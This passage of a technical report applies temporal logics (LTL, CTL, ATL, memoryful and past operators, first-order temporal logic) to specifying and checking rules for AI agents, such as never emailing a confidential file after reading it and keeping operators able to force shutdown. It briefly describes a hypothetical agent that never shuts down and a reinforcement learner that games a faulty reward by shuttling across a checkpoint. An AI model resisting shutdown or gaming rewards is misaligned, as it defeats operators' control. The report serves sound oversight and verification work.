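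Such proofs often assume fair scheduling, for example that a process that is ready to run infinitely often will eventually run. Lamport's linear logic can express this assumption, but his branching logic cannot. He also kept relying on the principle that φ either happens at some point or never happens, written F φ ∨ G ¬φ, which is true of every run. The branching version, AF φ ∨ AG ¬φ, is false in any state from which φ happens on some paths but not on others. Lamport did not think a more expressive logic was automatically better, since the purpose of a temporal logic is to hide irrelevant details. He thought even the "next" operator made a logic too expressive.

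Emerson and Halpern accepted the theorems but denied that they settle the matter, because the theorems compare only two particular languages. The CTL\* formula A(F φ ∨ G ¬φ) captures Lamport's principle and is true in every model. CTL\* also allows A in front of any LTL formula for fairness. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, where the aim is to know what is true on all runs. But LTL cannot express the claim that a program violates a property on *some* run, because the negation of an LTL formula is another LTL formula, which also has to be true of all runs.

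They also saw a need for branching time in specifications that require real alternatives. In their example, a process waiting for keyboard input should be able to wait forever, and also be able to receive a character and move on. A linear formula that permits both is also true of a degenerate program that can do only one of them. This matters most when software generates a program from the specification alone, because a linear specification doesn't rule out the degenerate program.

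CTL was favoured for a while because the time needed to check a model grows linearly with the length of a CTL formula but exponentially with the length of an LTL formula. By 2001 CTL was the dominant temporal language in industry. Defenders of linear time replied that engineers find CTL unintuitive, that it makes verifying a system component by component hard, and that it does not fit methods that combine proof with testing. They did not think LTL was expressive enough either. The difference in checking time matters little for a formula as short as G(e → G ¬b), and checking full CTL\* takes essentially no longer than checking LTL.

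The point about testing seems to matter most for AI agents. Nobody has a complete state graph of a language model together with its users and the websites it visits, but operators have logs and can evaluate an LTL formula directly on a log. Branching time is more useful for the parts of the system whose states engineers know, such as the permission system and the shutdown mechanism.

### "Does not", "cannot" and "can be made not to"

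A and E don't distinguish the agent's choices from anyone else's. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic, ATL, that does. In ATL's models, several players each choose a move at every step, and the moves together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the players in group C have a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the other players do. E is the case where C contains all the players, and A is the case where it contains none.

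Suppose every outgoing message passes through a gateway, a program that can allow or block it, and let b now mean that a message actually leaves. We can then make three different claims about the file rule.

| After reading the file, the agent ... | Formula | What one needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| does not send a message | G(e → G ¬b), evaluated on one run | the log of that run |
| cannot send a message | AG(e → AG ¬b) | a model of everything that could happen |
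| can be made not to send a message | ⟨⟨gateway⟩⟩ G(e → G ¬b) | such a model, with each choice assigned to a player |

If the model leaves the gateway free to pass or block any message, "cannot" is false, because on some path the gateway passes a message after a read. "Can be made not to" is true, because the gateway can block every message from the first read on, whatever the agent does. Once engineers install that strategy, no message gets through after a read on any path, so "cannot" becomes true of the agent and gateway together. Alur and colleagues call the search for such a strategy *controller synthesis*.

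The formula with ⟨⟨gateway⟩⟩ combines two temporal operators under one claim about strategy, so it belongs to a larger logic, ATL\*, where checking formulas takes doubly exponential time. But if the state includes one bit, seen, that records whether the agent has read the file yet, then ⟨⟨gateway⟩⟩ G ¬(seen ∧ b) expresses the same claim in plain ATL. The time to check it grows linearly with the size of the model and the length of the formula.

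These figures assume the players can see the whole state. Alur and colleagues show that the checking problem for ATL is undecidable in general when players have only partial information. A gateway that sees messages but not file reads can guarantee the rule by blocking every message from the moment the agent *might* have read the file, but it would then also block harmless messages in sessions where the agent never opens the file.

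Knowing that the agent "does not" send a message after reading the file is enough to judge whether a finished session complied with the rule. An organisation that wants assurance before the session starts needs to know that the agent "cannot" do so, and a record of good behaviour doesn't show that. A language model usually gives almost any tool call some probability, however small, so an accurate state graph of an agent with an unrestricted email tool will nearly always contain a path from reading the file to sending a message. The tools and the gateway have to block that path, and checking whether the agent "can be made not to" send the message tests whether they give engineers enough control to block it.

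For shutdown, it matters even more who makes the choices. EF off is true of an agent that shuts down only when it chooses to, because the formula requires only that shutdown be possible if all the players, including the agent, cooperate. Operators need AG(e → AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off), which means that from each read on, the operator always has a way to bring about shutdown, whatever the agent does. Alur and colleagues draw the same distinction for processors that share memory, where no processor should be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The CTL formula that engineers had used guaranteed only that a processor could get access if all the others cooperated.

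The ATL version is also more reliable when a system grows. If a component can guarantee some outcome by its own choices, so can any larger system that contains it. EF off can become false when engineers add a component, because the new component may block the only path to shutdown.

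## Why does a formula about the present state lose the agent's past?

The linear and branching versions of the file rule can give different results when the agent's choices depend on a past that the state does not record. A six-state model is enough to show how.

A session begins in the state *start*. The agent either opens the confidential file and moves to *read*, or works without the file and moves to *plain*. Both states lead to *desk*, where the agent has an email to a supplier ready to send. It then sends the email and ends in *sent*, or discards it and ends in *stop*. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, depends on the history. In *desk*, it discards the email if it has read the file and sends it otherwise. Each state's name is also an atomic proposition that is true only in that state, so "read" serves as e and "sent" as b.

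An engineer who has watched many sessions might draw a graph with these six states and an arrow for every step the agent has taken. Two arrows leave desk, one to sent and one to stop, and four paths lead through the graph.

| Path through the graph | Does the agent ever take it? | G(read → G ¬sent) |
|---|---|---|
| start, read, desk, stop | yes | true |
| start, plain, desk, sent | yes | true |
| start, read, desk, sent | no | false |
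| start, plain, desk, stop | no | true |

Every actual run satisfies the rule, but AG(read → AG ¬sent) is false of the graph because the graph has a path from read through desk to sent. This path joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. In Emerson and Halpern's terms, the agent's two runs are not fusion closed.

Switching from CTL to LTL does not help, because a program that checks G(read → G ¬sent) against the graph still goes through all four paths and finds the same violation. The formula is true only if one evaluates it on the runs themselves, for example on logs.

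The extra paths can only make a claim about all paths false, so the error for the file rule is a false alarm. If AG(read → AG ¬sent) had been true of the graph, the agent would keep the rule, provided that no arrow is missing. The error is more dangerous for requirements that something remain possible, because an extra path can make such a requirement true of the graph when the agent violates it. An agent with the opposite policy, which sends the email if it has read the file and otherwise discards it, has exactly the same graph. If stop is the state in which the agent has shut down, AG(read → EF stop) is true of that graph, yet this agent never shuts down after a read.

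### Bisimilar states

The formula AG ¬sent is true at desk if ¬sent is true at every state reachable from desk. The states read and plain are not reachable from desk, so they cannot affect the result. The same is true of any formula built from □, ◇ or CTL\*'s path quantifiers and future operators, however deeply they are nested. Its truth at a state depends only on that state and on what is reachable from it.

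Logicians make this precise with the notion of *bisimulation*. Take two models, or one model twice, and pair some states of the first with some states of the second. The pairing is a bisimulation if every pair meets two conditions:

- The same atomic propositions are true at both states.
- Whenever a step leads from one of them to some state, a step leads from the other to a state paired with it.

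Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation pairs them. Every CTL\* formula has the same truth value at bisimilar states. For the simplest case, where ◇ means "after some single step", the proof is by induction on the length of the formula. Atomic propositions agree by the first condition, and "not" and "and" preserve agreement. If ◇φ is true at one state, a step leads from it to a state t where φ is true. By the second condition, a step leads from the other state to some t′ paired with t. Since φ is shorter than ◇φ, it has the same value at t and t′ by induction, so ◇φ is true at the other state too. For path quantifiers, the proof matches whole paths step by step in the same way.

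Unwinding the agent's graph gives a tree whose nodes are histories. The state desk then appears twice, as "start, read, desk" and as "start, plain, desk". Both nodes have the same two continuations, so pairing histories that end in the same state gives a bisimulation, and no CTL\* formula is true at one node and false at the other. Pairing each history with its last state gives another bisimulation, between the tree and the graph, so unwinding alone never changes whether a CTL\* formula is true. Bozzelli, Murano and Sorrentino (2018), in *Results on Alternating-Time Temporal Logics with Linear Past*, note that this also holds for ATL\*, the logic of strategies that contains CTL\*, but not for formulas with past operators, whose truth at a node depends on the history from the root.

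We can also build a tree from only the agent's actual runs. In that tree, only stop follows "start, read, desk" and only sent follows "start, plain, desk". The two nodes fail the second condition, so they are not bisimilar, and AG(read → AG ¬sent) is true. So the CTL formula expresses the rule correctly when the model contains the right paths.

### Quantifiers that range over whole runs

Work on automated planning led to a different way of bringing the history back. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2003) wanted to specify how reliably a plan should achieve its goal when its actions can fail. The journal version, Pistore and Vardi (2007), contains an example with the same structure as the desk. Three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and the goal is to stack them into a tower and then take it down. The plan is to put B on A, put C on B, and then return C and then B to the table.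 The arrangement with B on A and C on the table occurs twice, and the plan prescribes a different action each time. Pistore and Vardi therefore define a plan as a function from sequences of states, not single states, to actions. A graph that recorded only the positions of the blocks would contain a path on which the agent puts B on A and immediately takes it off again, without ever building the tower.

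The tower can also collapse when the agent adds a block. Requiring success on every execution is then too strict, because the tower might collapse every time. Requiring success on only some execution is too weak, because a plan that stops after the first collapse would pass. Pistore and Vardi define several requirements in between. One of them, written AE.φ, requires that every finite execution can be extended so that the whole execution satisfies φ. This allows a plan that starts again after each collapse but rules out one that stops.

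The obvious CTL\* version, AG Eφ ("at every node, some path satisfies φ"), leaves out the agent's past because E in CTL\* ranges over paths that begin at the present node. Once the agent has built the tower, taken it down and stopped for good, no path from that node contains a tower, so AG Eφ is false even though the agent has done its job.

Kupferman and Vardi (2006), in *Memoryful branching-time logic*, changed which paths the quantifier ranges over. In their logic, mCTL\*, Eψ is true at a node s if some path that starts at the root and goes through s satisfies ψ. They call this quantifier "memoryful" and the one in CTL\* "memoryless", because CTL\* discards the computation that led to the node. With the memoryful quantifier, AG Eφ means exactly the same as AE.φ.

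The two readings differ at desk in the agent's unwound graph. The table gives the truth values of E F(read ∧ F sent), which means "on some path the agent reads the file and later sends the email".

| Node | Memoryless E | Memoryful E |
|---|---|---|
| start, read, desk | false | true |
| start, plain, desk | false | false |

No path that begins at desk contains a read, so the memoryless formula is false at both nodes. The memoryful formula is true at the first node because its evaluation includes the read in that node's history.

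Yet memoryful quantifiers do not remove the false alarm. The two readings are the same at the root because every path through the root starts there. The path "start, read, desk, sent" is still in the tree, so A G(read → G ¬sent) is false on either reading.

Kupferman and Vardi prove that mCTL\* can express exactly what CTL\* can, though some mCTL\* formulas are exponentially shorter than any CTL\* equivalent. The result depends on a special proposition, *present*, which is true only at the node where the quantifier is evaluated. Without it, a memoryful formula cannot mark where the past ends and the future begins. For example, "whenever the agent is at the desk and has read the file, it stops at the next step" is AG((desk ∧ O read) → AX stop). Since each node in the tree has only one past, one can remove the past operator O by starting from the read, which gives AG(read → AG(desk → AX stop)).

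CTL\*'s error on the example must come from the model rather than from an inability to express dependence on history. mCTL\* can refer to the whole run, yet it expresses the same properties as CTL\*, only more briefly. The agent with the opposite policy shows this without a theorem. It breaks the rule whenever it reads the file, while the original agent never breaks it, but both have the same graph of six states and six arrows. A formula is either true or false of that graph, so no formula in any logic can pass one agent and fail the other.

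Checking a model against a CTL\* formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, but the more concise mCTL\* needs exponential memory in the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi show that this already holds for formulas of the form AG Eψ. The file rule doesn't need such a formula. Pistore and Vardi prove that for goals of the form G q, where q describes a single state, AE.φ is equivalent to requiring φ on every execution. Their reasoning extends to every safety property, because a run that violates one has a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the property.

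### Four places to put the history

To give the right verdict on the agent, a method must take into account that the agent does not send the email after reading the file. The methods below differ in where they store the history. The last column shows the resources each method needs in the worst case.

| Where the history goes | The file rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| a bit in the state | AG(read → AG ¬sent), with desk split in two | up to 2ⁿ copies of each state for n bits |
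| past operators | G(sent → ¬O read) | memory polynomial in the formula's length, as for LTL |
| memoryful quantifiers | A G(read → G ¬sent) | memory exponential in the formula's length |
| a modality over action sequences | [true\*·e·true\*·b]false | one search of the graph for each rule |

On the original graph, all four formulas are false. Only the first row changes the model.

If the state records whether the agent has read the file, the state desk splits into two copies, one for agents that have read it and one for agents that have not. The formula is still false if both copies keep both arrows, because the copies are then bisimilar in the old vocabulary. The engineer also has to delete the arrow from the first copy to sent, which requires knowing the agent's policy. Once the arrow from the second copy to stop is deleted as well, the graph has seven states instead of six, its paths are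 exactly the agent's two runs, and AG(read → AG ¬sent) is true.

With n such bits, each state can have up to 2ⁿ copies, which is 1,024 for ten rules and over a million for twenty. Many of the combinations are usually unreachable. We can also check the rules one at a time, with a single bit for each, as long as the agent's choices do not depend on the other bits. If the agent's policy depends on several past events at once, the model must include a bit for each of them. A language model typically receives the session transcript as input before each action, so its choices may depend on anything in it, and a fully accurate state would have to include the whole transcript.

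For conventional control software, engineers can choose the bits themselves. In *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke lock complex*, Groote and Volk (2025) model the controller of two ship locks and a flood barrier in the Netherlands. One of the model's nine parameters records whether the barrier is in an emergency. An operator's command sets it and a later command clears it, much like a ban that a human can lift. The rule "After an emergency command, the barrier does not move until someone ends the emergency" then becomes a statement about the present state. The model has fewer than 400 lines but 1.6 × 10¹⁵ states. Checking them one by one at a million per second would take about fifty years, so a checker has to handle them in large groups. Groote and Volk still verified all 53 requirements.

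**Past operators.** The formula G(sent → ¬O read) is false of the original graph for the same reason as the others. But O makes it easy to write the agent's policy down as an assumption:

G((desk ∧ O read) → X ¬sent) → G(read → G ¬sent)

This is true on all four paths. On "start, read, desk, sent" the assumption is false, so the path no longer counts against the rule. The graph still has six states, and the formula now includes the knowledge about the policy.

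Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, recall that adding past operators to LTL does not increase its expressive power or change the worst-case complexity class of checking. They also prove that past operators can make formulas exponentially shorter. Their example requires every step that agrees with the first step on n given propositions to agree with it on one further proposition. A formula with past operators can express this in length proportional to n because it can refer back to the first step directly, while any LTL formula without them needs length exponential in n.

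Sometimes a rule should ignore part of the past. Suppose that every message needs an earlier approval, and that approvals lapse when someone resets the agent. G(reset → G(sent → O approved)) does not say this, because an approval from before the reset still makes O approved true. Laroussinie and colleagues add an operator N, "from now on", which drops all steps before the present one. G(reset → N G(sent → O approved)) accepts only approvals given since the reset. With N, checking a model takes exponential memory in the worst case, as with memoryful quantifiers. On a single run the difficulty disappears, since they give a method that takes polynomial time. (For this rule the "since" operator would also do: each message after a reset must satisfy ¬reset S approved.)

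In branching time, "past" can mean two things. In *Once and for all*, Kupferman, Pnueli and Vardi distinguish a branching past, where a moment may have several possible pasts, from a linear past, where it has only one. The state desk in the graph has a branching past because the agent may have come from read or from plain, while each of the two desk nodes in the tree has a linear past. In *The Complexity of CTL∗ + Linear Past*, Bozzelli (2008) considers the linear view better suited to constraints on behaviour, because the past of a machine state means little for such constraints.

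Even with a linear past, a past operator that follows a path quantifier has two possible interpretations. Under the "local" interpretation, it looks back only to the node where the quantifier begins, so O read after a quantifier at desk is false whatever the agent did before. Under the memoryful interpretation, it looks back to the root. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that memoryful formulas can be exponentially shorter than local ones. Both logics express exactly what CTL\* does, but the known translations into CTL\* can lengthen a formula by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. An engineer who writes O in a branching-time tool should therefore check which interpretation the tool uses, because the local one can ignore an earlier read without warning.

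Some logics label the arrows of a graph instead of its states, so that e (reading the file) and b (sending a message) are actions. In these logics, the modal formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every sequence of actions that matches the pattern α. In [true\*·e·true\*·b]false, "true\*" matches any number of actions of any kind, so the whole pattern matches any sequence in which the agent reads the file and later sends a message. Since "false" is never true, the formula holds exactly when no such sequence is possible. Each action is a separate step, so this is the strict form of the rule.

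The checker evaluates this formula once, at start, and the pattern covers both the read and the message, so no part of the formula has to be evaluated at desk without information about the read. The checker can search the graph while tracking how much of the pattern it has matched: no read yet, a read, or a read followed by a message. This is the history bit again, but the checker maintains it, so the engineer's model doesn't change. For n rules, the checker can run n such searches instead of building a graph with 2ⁿ copies of each state. But the search still finds the path from read through desk to sent, because nothing in the graph excludes it.

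Groote and Volk wrote their requirements in the modal mu-calculus, which can define such modalities. Twelve of the requirements concern causes. For instance, the controller may tell a gate to open only if an operator has commanded this since the last instruction to that gate. The main part of that rule is [true\*·i·(¬c)\*·o]false, where i is any instruction to the gate, c is the operator's command, o is the instruction to open, and (¬c)\* is any number of actions other than c. One of their requirements takes more than 200 lines, and they attribute the length of their formulas mainly to the possibility that lights, sensors and motors fail.

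*Branching-Time Logics with Path Relativisation* (Latte and Lange, 2014) attaches a pattern to the path quantifiers of CTL\*, so that "on every path" means "on every path that fits the pattern". For the agent, the pattern could exclude going from desk to sent after a read. The rule would then be true on the original graph, but only because the pattern encodes the agent's policy, as the assumption with O does.

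### Masking a learning agent's actions

Removing the arrow from desk to sent is justified only if the agent never takes that step. If nobody can inspect the policy, it is safer to make this true by taking the action away. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) does this for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A *mask* assigns each action a formula that contains only past operators. At each step, the agent may choose only actions whose formulas are true of the history so far. For the file rule, the formula for sending is ¬O read, and every other action is always available.

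As in the planning method of Bonassi and colleagues, the mask needs to store only one bit for each part of a formula, not the whole history. Varricchione and colleagues add these bits to the agent's state. They are the history bits described above and have the same drawback. The number of bits grows only linearly with the length of the mask, but the number of possible states can grow exponentially. In the enlarged state space, the best permitted action depends on the present state alone, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent can still learn the best policy that obeys the mask, assuming the mask always leaves at least one action.

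An older method uses a *shield*. Like a mask, a shield is a program that restricts the agent's actions, but software generates it from a future formula and an abstract model of the environment. Building a shield can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask with access to the same information as a shield can impose any restriction that the shield can. A mask needs no model of the environment, but its designer has to work out when each action is safe.

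In their version of a standard example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Up to two litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to one litre flows out. The mask lets the agent open the valve only at 93 litres or less and close it only at 4 litres or more, which leaves room for three seconds of flow. The designer has to find these margins by hand, whereas the procedure that generates a shield derives them from the model. The file rule needs no margin because the mask blocks the forbidden action itself.

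Varricchione and colleagues report two experiments, both on five-by-five grids. In the first, a robot brings drinks and snacks to four guests at a party. It must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or a second snack. The robot cannot tell children from adults and does not remember whom it has served, but the mask has access to this information. The researchers compared the masked robot with one that earned extra reward for keeping the rules but could break them. Each robot trained in ten runs of 4,000 episodes. The masked robot learned to complete all four deliveries sooner and reached a higher median reward, which fits earlier findings that agents learn faster when they have fewer actions to choose from. It could not break the rules, whereas the other robot broke them a median of 164.5 times.

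The second experiment used a boat race designed to expose a faulty reward. The boat loses one point per step and gains three for each checkpoint it enters clockwise, so it can score well by shuttling across a single checkpoint. The mask permits a move west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one, and similar formulas restrict the other directions. In ten runs of 200,000 steps, the unmasked boat learned to shuttle and made no net progress around the track, while the masked boat learned to complete laps. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the four formulas nearly specify the right route. The experiment confirms only that a mask can stop an agent from exploiting a flaw that someone knew about beforehand.

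In both experiments, the mask received correct information about every fact in its formulas. If a mask receives no information about whether the agent has read the file, it cannot evaluate ¬O read. Varricchione and colleagues planned to study this case using methods for evaluating temporal formulas on incomplete runs. They also planned to extend masking to several agents and to continuous actions, such as steering by an angle. Neither experiment involved a language model, but ContrAgent applies history-dependent blocking to language models' tool calls.

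## What goes wrong when the rule speaks of all files, people or permissions?

The rules so far cover one confidential file. An organisation with thousands of confidential files wants a single rule for all of them, such as "the agent never sends out a file after reading it". *First-order temporal logic* can express this. It adds the quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("for some x"), and predicates, which at each step are true of some things and false of others. The predicate Read(x) means the agent reads file x, and Send(x) means it sends the contents of x outside.

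The formula ∀x □(Read(x) → ¬Send(x)) can be true even when the agent breaks the rule, because it only rules out reading and sending a file at the same step. Suppose the agent reads file f at step 1, sends it at step 2, and touches no other file. For f, the conditional is true at step 1 because Send(f) is false, and at step 2 because Read(f) is false. For every other file, it is true at both steps because the agent never reads that file. The formula is therefore true at both steps, whichever of them □ covers.

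This is the same mistake as G(e → ¬b), which only forbids reading and sending at the same step, but the variable makes it harder to notice. Using x on both sides of the arrow only ensures that both predicates are about the same file, though it can seem to connect the read with the later message. The formula is still false only if both predicates are true at the same step.

Adding a second □ is not enough. In S5, ∀x □(Read(x) → □¬Send(x)) forbids the agent from sending a file even before reading it, for the reason given earlier for a single file. The added operator has to respect the order of time:

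∀x G(Read(x) → G ¬Send(x))

Another option is to keep the form of the tempting formula but change the predicate. Let HasRead(x) become true when the agent reads x and stay true from then on. Then ∀x G(HasRead(x) → ¬Send(x)) is correct, even though it compares the two predicates at a single step, because HasRead records past reads. This is the history bit from the previous section, with one bit for each file. Someone has to maintain these bits, and if a restart of the agent's software clears them, the formula will be true of sessions that break the rule.

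Many rules about all files need no quantifier. The rule "after reading any confidential file, the agent sends nothing outside" can be written as G(e → G ¬b), where e means "the agent reads some confidential file" and b means "the agent sends something outside". A quantifier is only needed when the later part of a rule refers to the same thing as the earlier part. Even then, an engineer who knows all the files in advance can write a separate copy of G(e → G ¬b) for each file, but this doesn't work when the agent can create files.

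### Files that appear and disappear

The *domain* of a step is the set of things that quantifiers range over at that step. If the domain contains only what exists at that step, a ∀x at the front of a formula covers only the files that exist when the session starts. In G ∀x(Read(x) → G ¬Send(x)), the quantifier comes after G, so it covers the files that exist at each step.

Two short sessions show the difference. In one, the agent lists a folder, creates a notes file, reads it back and emails it. In the other, it reads a draft, deletes it, and then emails the text, which is still in its session transcript. Both sessions break the rule, so a correct formula should be false for both. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

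| Formula | New file | Deleted file |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x G(Read(x) → G ¬Send(x)) | **true** | false |
| G ∀x(Read(x) → G ¬Send(x)) | false | false |
| G ∀x(Send(x) → ¬O Read(x)) | false | **true** |

The top formula misses the new file because the notes do not exist at step 1. The bottom one checks each message for an earlier read, which for a single file was equivalent to checking each read for a later message. Here it fails, because the draft is no longer in the domain when the agent sends its text. The middle formula selects the draft while it still exists and then follows it. (This assumes that Send can be true of a file that no longer exists. Some versions of the logic make every predicate false of such things, and then all three formulas miss the deleted file.)

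Logicians know this problem from the *Barcan formula*, named after Ruth Barcan. Its temporal version is ∀x G φ → G ∀x φ, "if everything that exists now will always be φ, then at every step everything will be φ". It holds for every φ if nothing new comes into existence. The session with the new file is a counterexample, since the top formula in the table is true of it and the middle one is false. The *converse Barcan formula*, G ∀x φ → ∀x G φ, holds for every φ if nothing ceases to exist, and deleting the draft makes it fail. Arthur Prior rejected such principles for tense logic. They would let one infer from "there was a file that the agent read" that a file it read still exists.

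The alternative is a fixed domain, which contains everything that exists at any point in the run. Chomicki and Toman define first-order temporal logic this way in *Temporal Logic in Database Query Languages*. Their quantifiers range over the same data at every instant, and only the relations change, such as who has entered a room. Both Barcan formulas then hold, so ∀x and G can swap places, and all three formulas in the table give the right verdict on both sessions. If a rule depends on whether something currently exists, one can add a predicate Exists(x). For rules about agents, a fixed domain seems the better choice, because information persists after the file that contained it is gone. A monitor does not need a list of future files, since neither Read nor Send is true of a file before it appears in the log.

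Even when the domain is fixed, the order of a quantifier and a temporal operator can change a rule's meaning. Suppose a company requires human supervision throughout a session. G ∃x OnDuty(x) means that at every step somebody is on duty, which allows shifts. ∃x G OnDuty(x) means that the same person is on duty the whole time.

### Carrying a value forward

Some rules compare a later event with a particular object from an earlier one. "After a refund to account y, never a refund to another account" is an example, and its formula is:

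G ∀y(Refund(y) → G ∀z(Refund(z) → z = y))

If the agent refunds account A at step 3, the outer G and ∀y cover the case where the step is 3 and y is A. The inner G then covers step 3 and all later steps, with y still standing for A. Another refund to A at step 6 is allowed because z = y is true. A refund to B at step 8 would make the formula false, as would one at step 3.

The inner G is needed here too, because the formula would otherwise compare only refunds made in the same step.

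Without variables, the rule needs a separate clause for each ordered pair of accounts. For 1,000 accounts that is 999,000 clauses, and someone has to add more whenever a customer opens an account. A proposition such as "the agent refunds another account" would not help, because which accounts count as "another" depends on which account the agent refunded earlier.

Privacy law contains many rules of this kind. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, study the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US law on health information. One of their examples allows an organisation to send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. Leaving out the purpose and the type of information, one can write this as:

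G ∀p ∀m ∀q((Send(p, m) ∧ About(m, q)) → (DoctorOf(p, q) ∨ O Consents(q, p)))

Here Send(p, m) means that message m goes to person p, About(m, q) means that m concerns patient q, and Consents(q, p) means that q agrees to p as a recipient. The variables ensure that the consent comes from the right patient and covers the right recipient. A formula with a single proposition "consent" would allow a message about one patient because another had signed a form.

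In this version consent never expires, because O covers the whole run so far. To let patients withdraw it, one can replace the last part with (¬Withdraws(q, p)) S Consents(q, p), where S is "since". Chomicki and Toman use the same construction to find who is in a room, counting a person as in it if they have entered and not left since. Their "since" excludes the present instant, so when John enters at 8:30 and leaves at 10:30, their formula places him in the room from 8:31 to 10:30 inclusive. Under that convention, a patient's consent would still count at the step where she withdraws it, whereas under this report's "since" it would already have stopped counting.

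The value to carry forward can also be a time. Garg and colleagues use a *freeze* operator for this, where ↓t. φ means that φ is true with t standing for the time of the present step. One of their examples requires a records department to answer a patient's request at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. The formula stores the time of the request, stores the time of the answer, and compares them. For the agent, a ban on sending a file within 24 hours of reading it is:

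G ↓t. ∀x(Read(x) → G ↓u.(u ≤ t + 24 → ¬Send(x)))

### "Now"

Comparing many objects at two different moments is harder. Take the requirement "at some point, the agent will hold none of the permissions it holds now". Two formulas come close:

- ∀x(Holds(x) → F ¬Holds(x)) lets the agent lose its permissions at different times. If it first holds {p, q}, then {q}, then {p}, the formula is true, although at every step the agent holds at least one of the original permissions.
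- F ∀x ¬Holds(x) requires the agent to hold no permissions at all. If {p, q} gives way to {r} for the rest of the session, the formula is false, although the agent has lost both p and q.

The "now" operator, studied by the philosopher Hans Kamp, solves this problem. Kamp sent Prior his seminar notes on the logic of "now" in 1967 and published a paper on it in 1971, according to *关于"现在"算子冗余性的一个注记* (a note on the redundancy of the "now" operator; 孙 and 郭, 2023). His semantics evaluates a formula relative to two times. Temporal operators change one of them, while the other stays fixed at the time where the evaluation began. "Now φ" is true if φ is true at the fixed time. The requirement becomes F ∀x(Now Holds(x) → ¬Holds(x)), which has the same structure as an example in *Logic 2*, "everyone who is now rich will one day be poor".

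Without quantifiers, "now" is redundant. Now p always refers to the start of the evaluation, so it has the same value wherever it appears inside a formula's temporal operators. One can therefore replace it with "true" if p is true at the start and with "false" if p is false. For example, F(Now p ∧ q) is equivalent to p ∧ F q.

This method fails with quantifiers. In F ∀x(Now Holds(x) → ¬Holds(x)), the value of Now Holds(x) depends on x, and ∀x comes after F, so there is no single truth value to substitute. Moving ∀x to the front would again let the agent lose its permissions at different times. Kamp and Frank Vlach argued that the Now operator cannot be eliminated from quantified tense logic, and philosophers have used this to argue for talking about times directly.

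For agents the loss is small, because operators evaluate rules at the start of a session. Only the first step has no previous step, so only that step satisfies ¬Y true. When evaluation begins there, O(¬Y true ∧ Holds(x)) means the same as Now Holds(x), and F ∀x(O(¬Y true ∧ Holds(x)) → ¬Holds(x)) expresses the requirement with ordinary operators.

Kamp's "now" operator is also limited, because inside G it still refers to the start of the evaluation, not to the step that G has reached. Logic 2 points out that Now p → p is true at all times in all models, but G(Now p → p) is not, since p can be true at first and false later. A rule that compares every step with later ones therefore needs something stronger than "now".

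### Two moments with the same permissions

Suppose an organisation wants an agent never to regain exactly the permissions it held at some earlier time. First-order temporal logic cannot express this rule, even though it is a safety property. Once the agent has regained an old set of permissions, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

The limit comes from database theory. Chomicki and Toman consider the question of whether there are two distinct instants at which a relation contains exactly the same values. They report that no formula of first-order temporal logic expresses it, and credit the result to Abiteboul, Herr and Van den Bussche and to Toman and Niwiński, who published it in separate papers in 1996. If Holds(t, x) means that the agent holds permission x at time t, a formula with explicit times expresses it easily:

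∃t₁ ∃t₂(t₁ < t₂ ∧ ∀x(Holds(t₁, x) ↔ Holds(t₂, x)))

In this formula, ∀x covers a comparison between two times, but a temporal formula is evaluated at one step at a time. Its variables can carry a few objects from one step to another, but the number of variables is fixed, while a set of permissions can be any size.

The natural way to write "at some step, the agent holds exactly the permissions that it held at some earlier step" is F ∀x(Holds(x) ↔ Y O Holds(x)), but O can go back to a different step for each permission. If the agent holds {p}, then {q}, then {p, q}, the formula is true at the third step because the agent has held both p and q before, even though it has never held them together before.

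The rule about regaining permissions is slightly different from the database question. Simply negating the formula with explicit times would forbid the agent's permissions from staying the same between two steps. "Regain" implies a change in between, so the rule is:

∀t₁ ∀t₂ ∀t₃((t₁ < t₂ ∧ t₂ < t₃ ∧ ∃x ¬(Holds(t₁, x) ↔ Holds(t₂, x))) → ∃x ¬(Holds(t₁, x) ↔ Holds(t₃, x)))

If the permissions at t₂ differ from those at t₁, the permissions at any later time t₃ must also differ from those at t₁.

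First-order temporal logic cannot express this version either. If the agent holds the same set at two steps, then either the set stayed the same between some pair of neighbouring steps, or it changed and later returned. The formula F(X true ∧ ∀x(Holds(x) ↔ X Holds(x))) expresses the first case. If some formula expressed the second, joining the two with "or" would give a formula for the database question, and no such formula exists.

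The result does not apply if the list of permissions is fixed. Ten permissions can form 1,024 different sets. For each set, let s mean that the agent holds exactly that set, and take the LTL formula G(s → G(¬s → G ¬s)). The conjunction of these 1,024 formulas expresses the rule. Twenty permissions would require over a million formulas, and if the permissions are for individual files and the agent can create new files, no finite list of formulas is enough.

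Adding more temporal operators does not generally help. For propositional logic over a linear order, Kamp proved that "since" and "until" can define every temporal operator that is definable in first-order terms. Chomicki and Toman contrast this with the quantified case, where no finite number of additional first-order definable operators makes the database question expressible, and neither do operators based on regular expressions or fixpoints. Operators that evaluate formulas at several times at once can express it, but they still cannot express everything that explicit references to times can.

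### What the remedies cost

Explicit time variables remove the limit. Chomicki and Toman note that many, if not most, other temporal query languages use them, including various extensions of the database language SQL. However, they make the intermediate results larger. In first-order temporal logic, each part of a formula has, for each step, a set of objects that make it true. A part with two time variables has a result for each pair of steps, and a session of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs.

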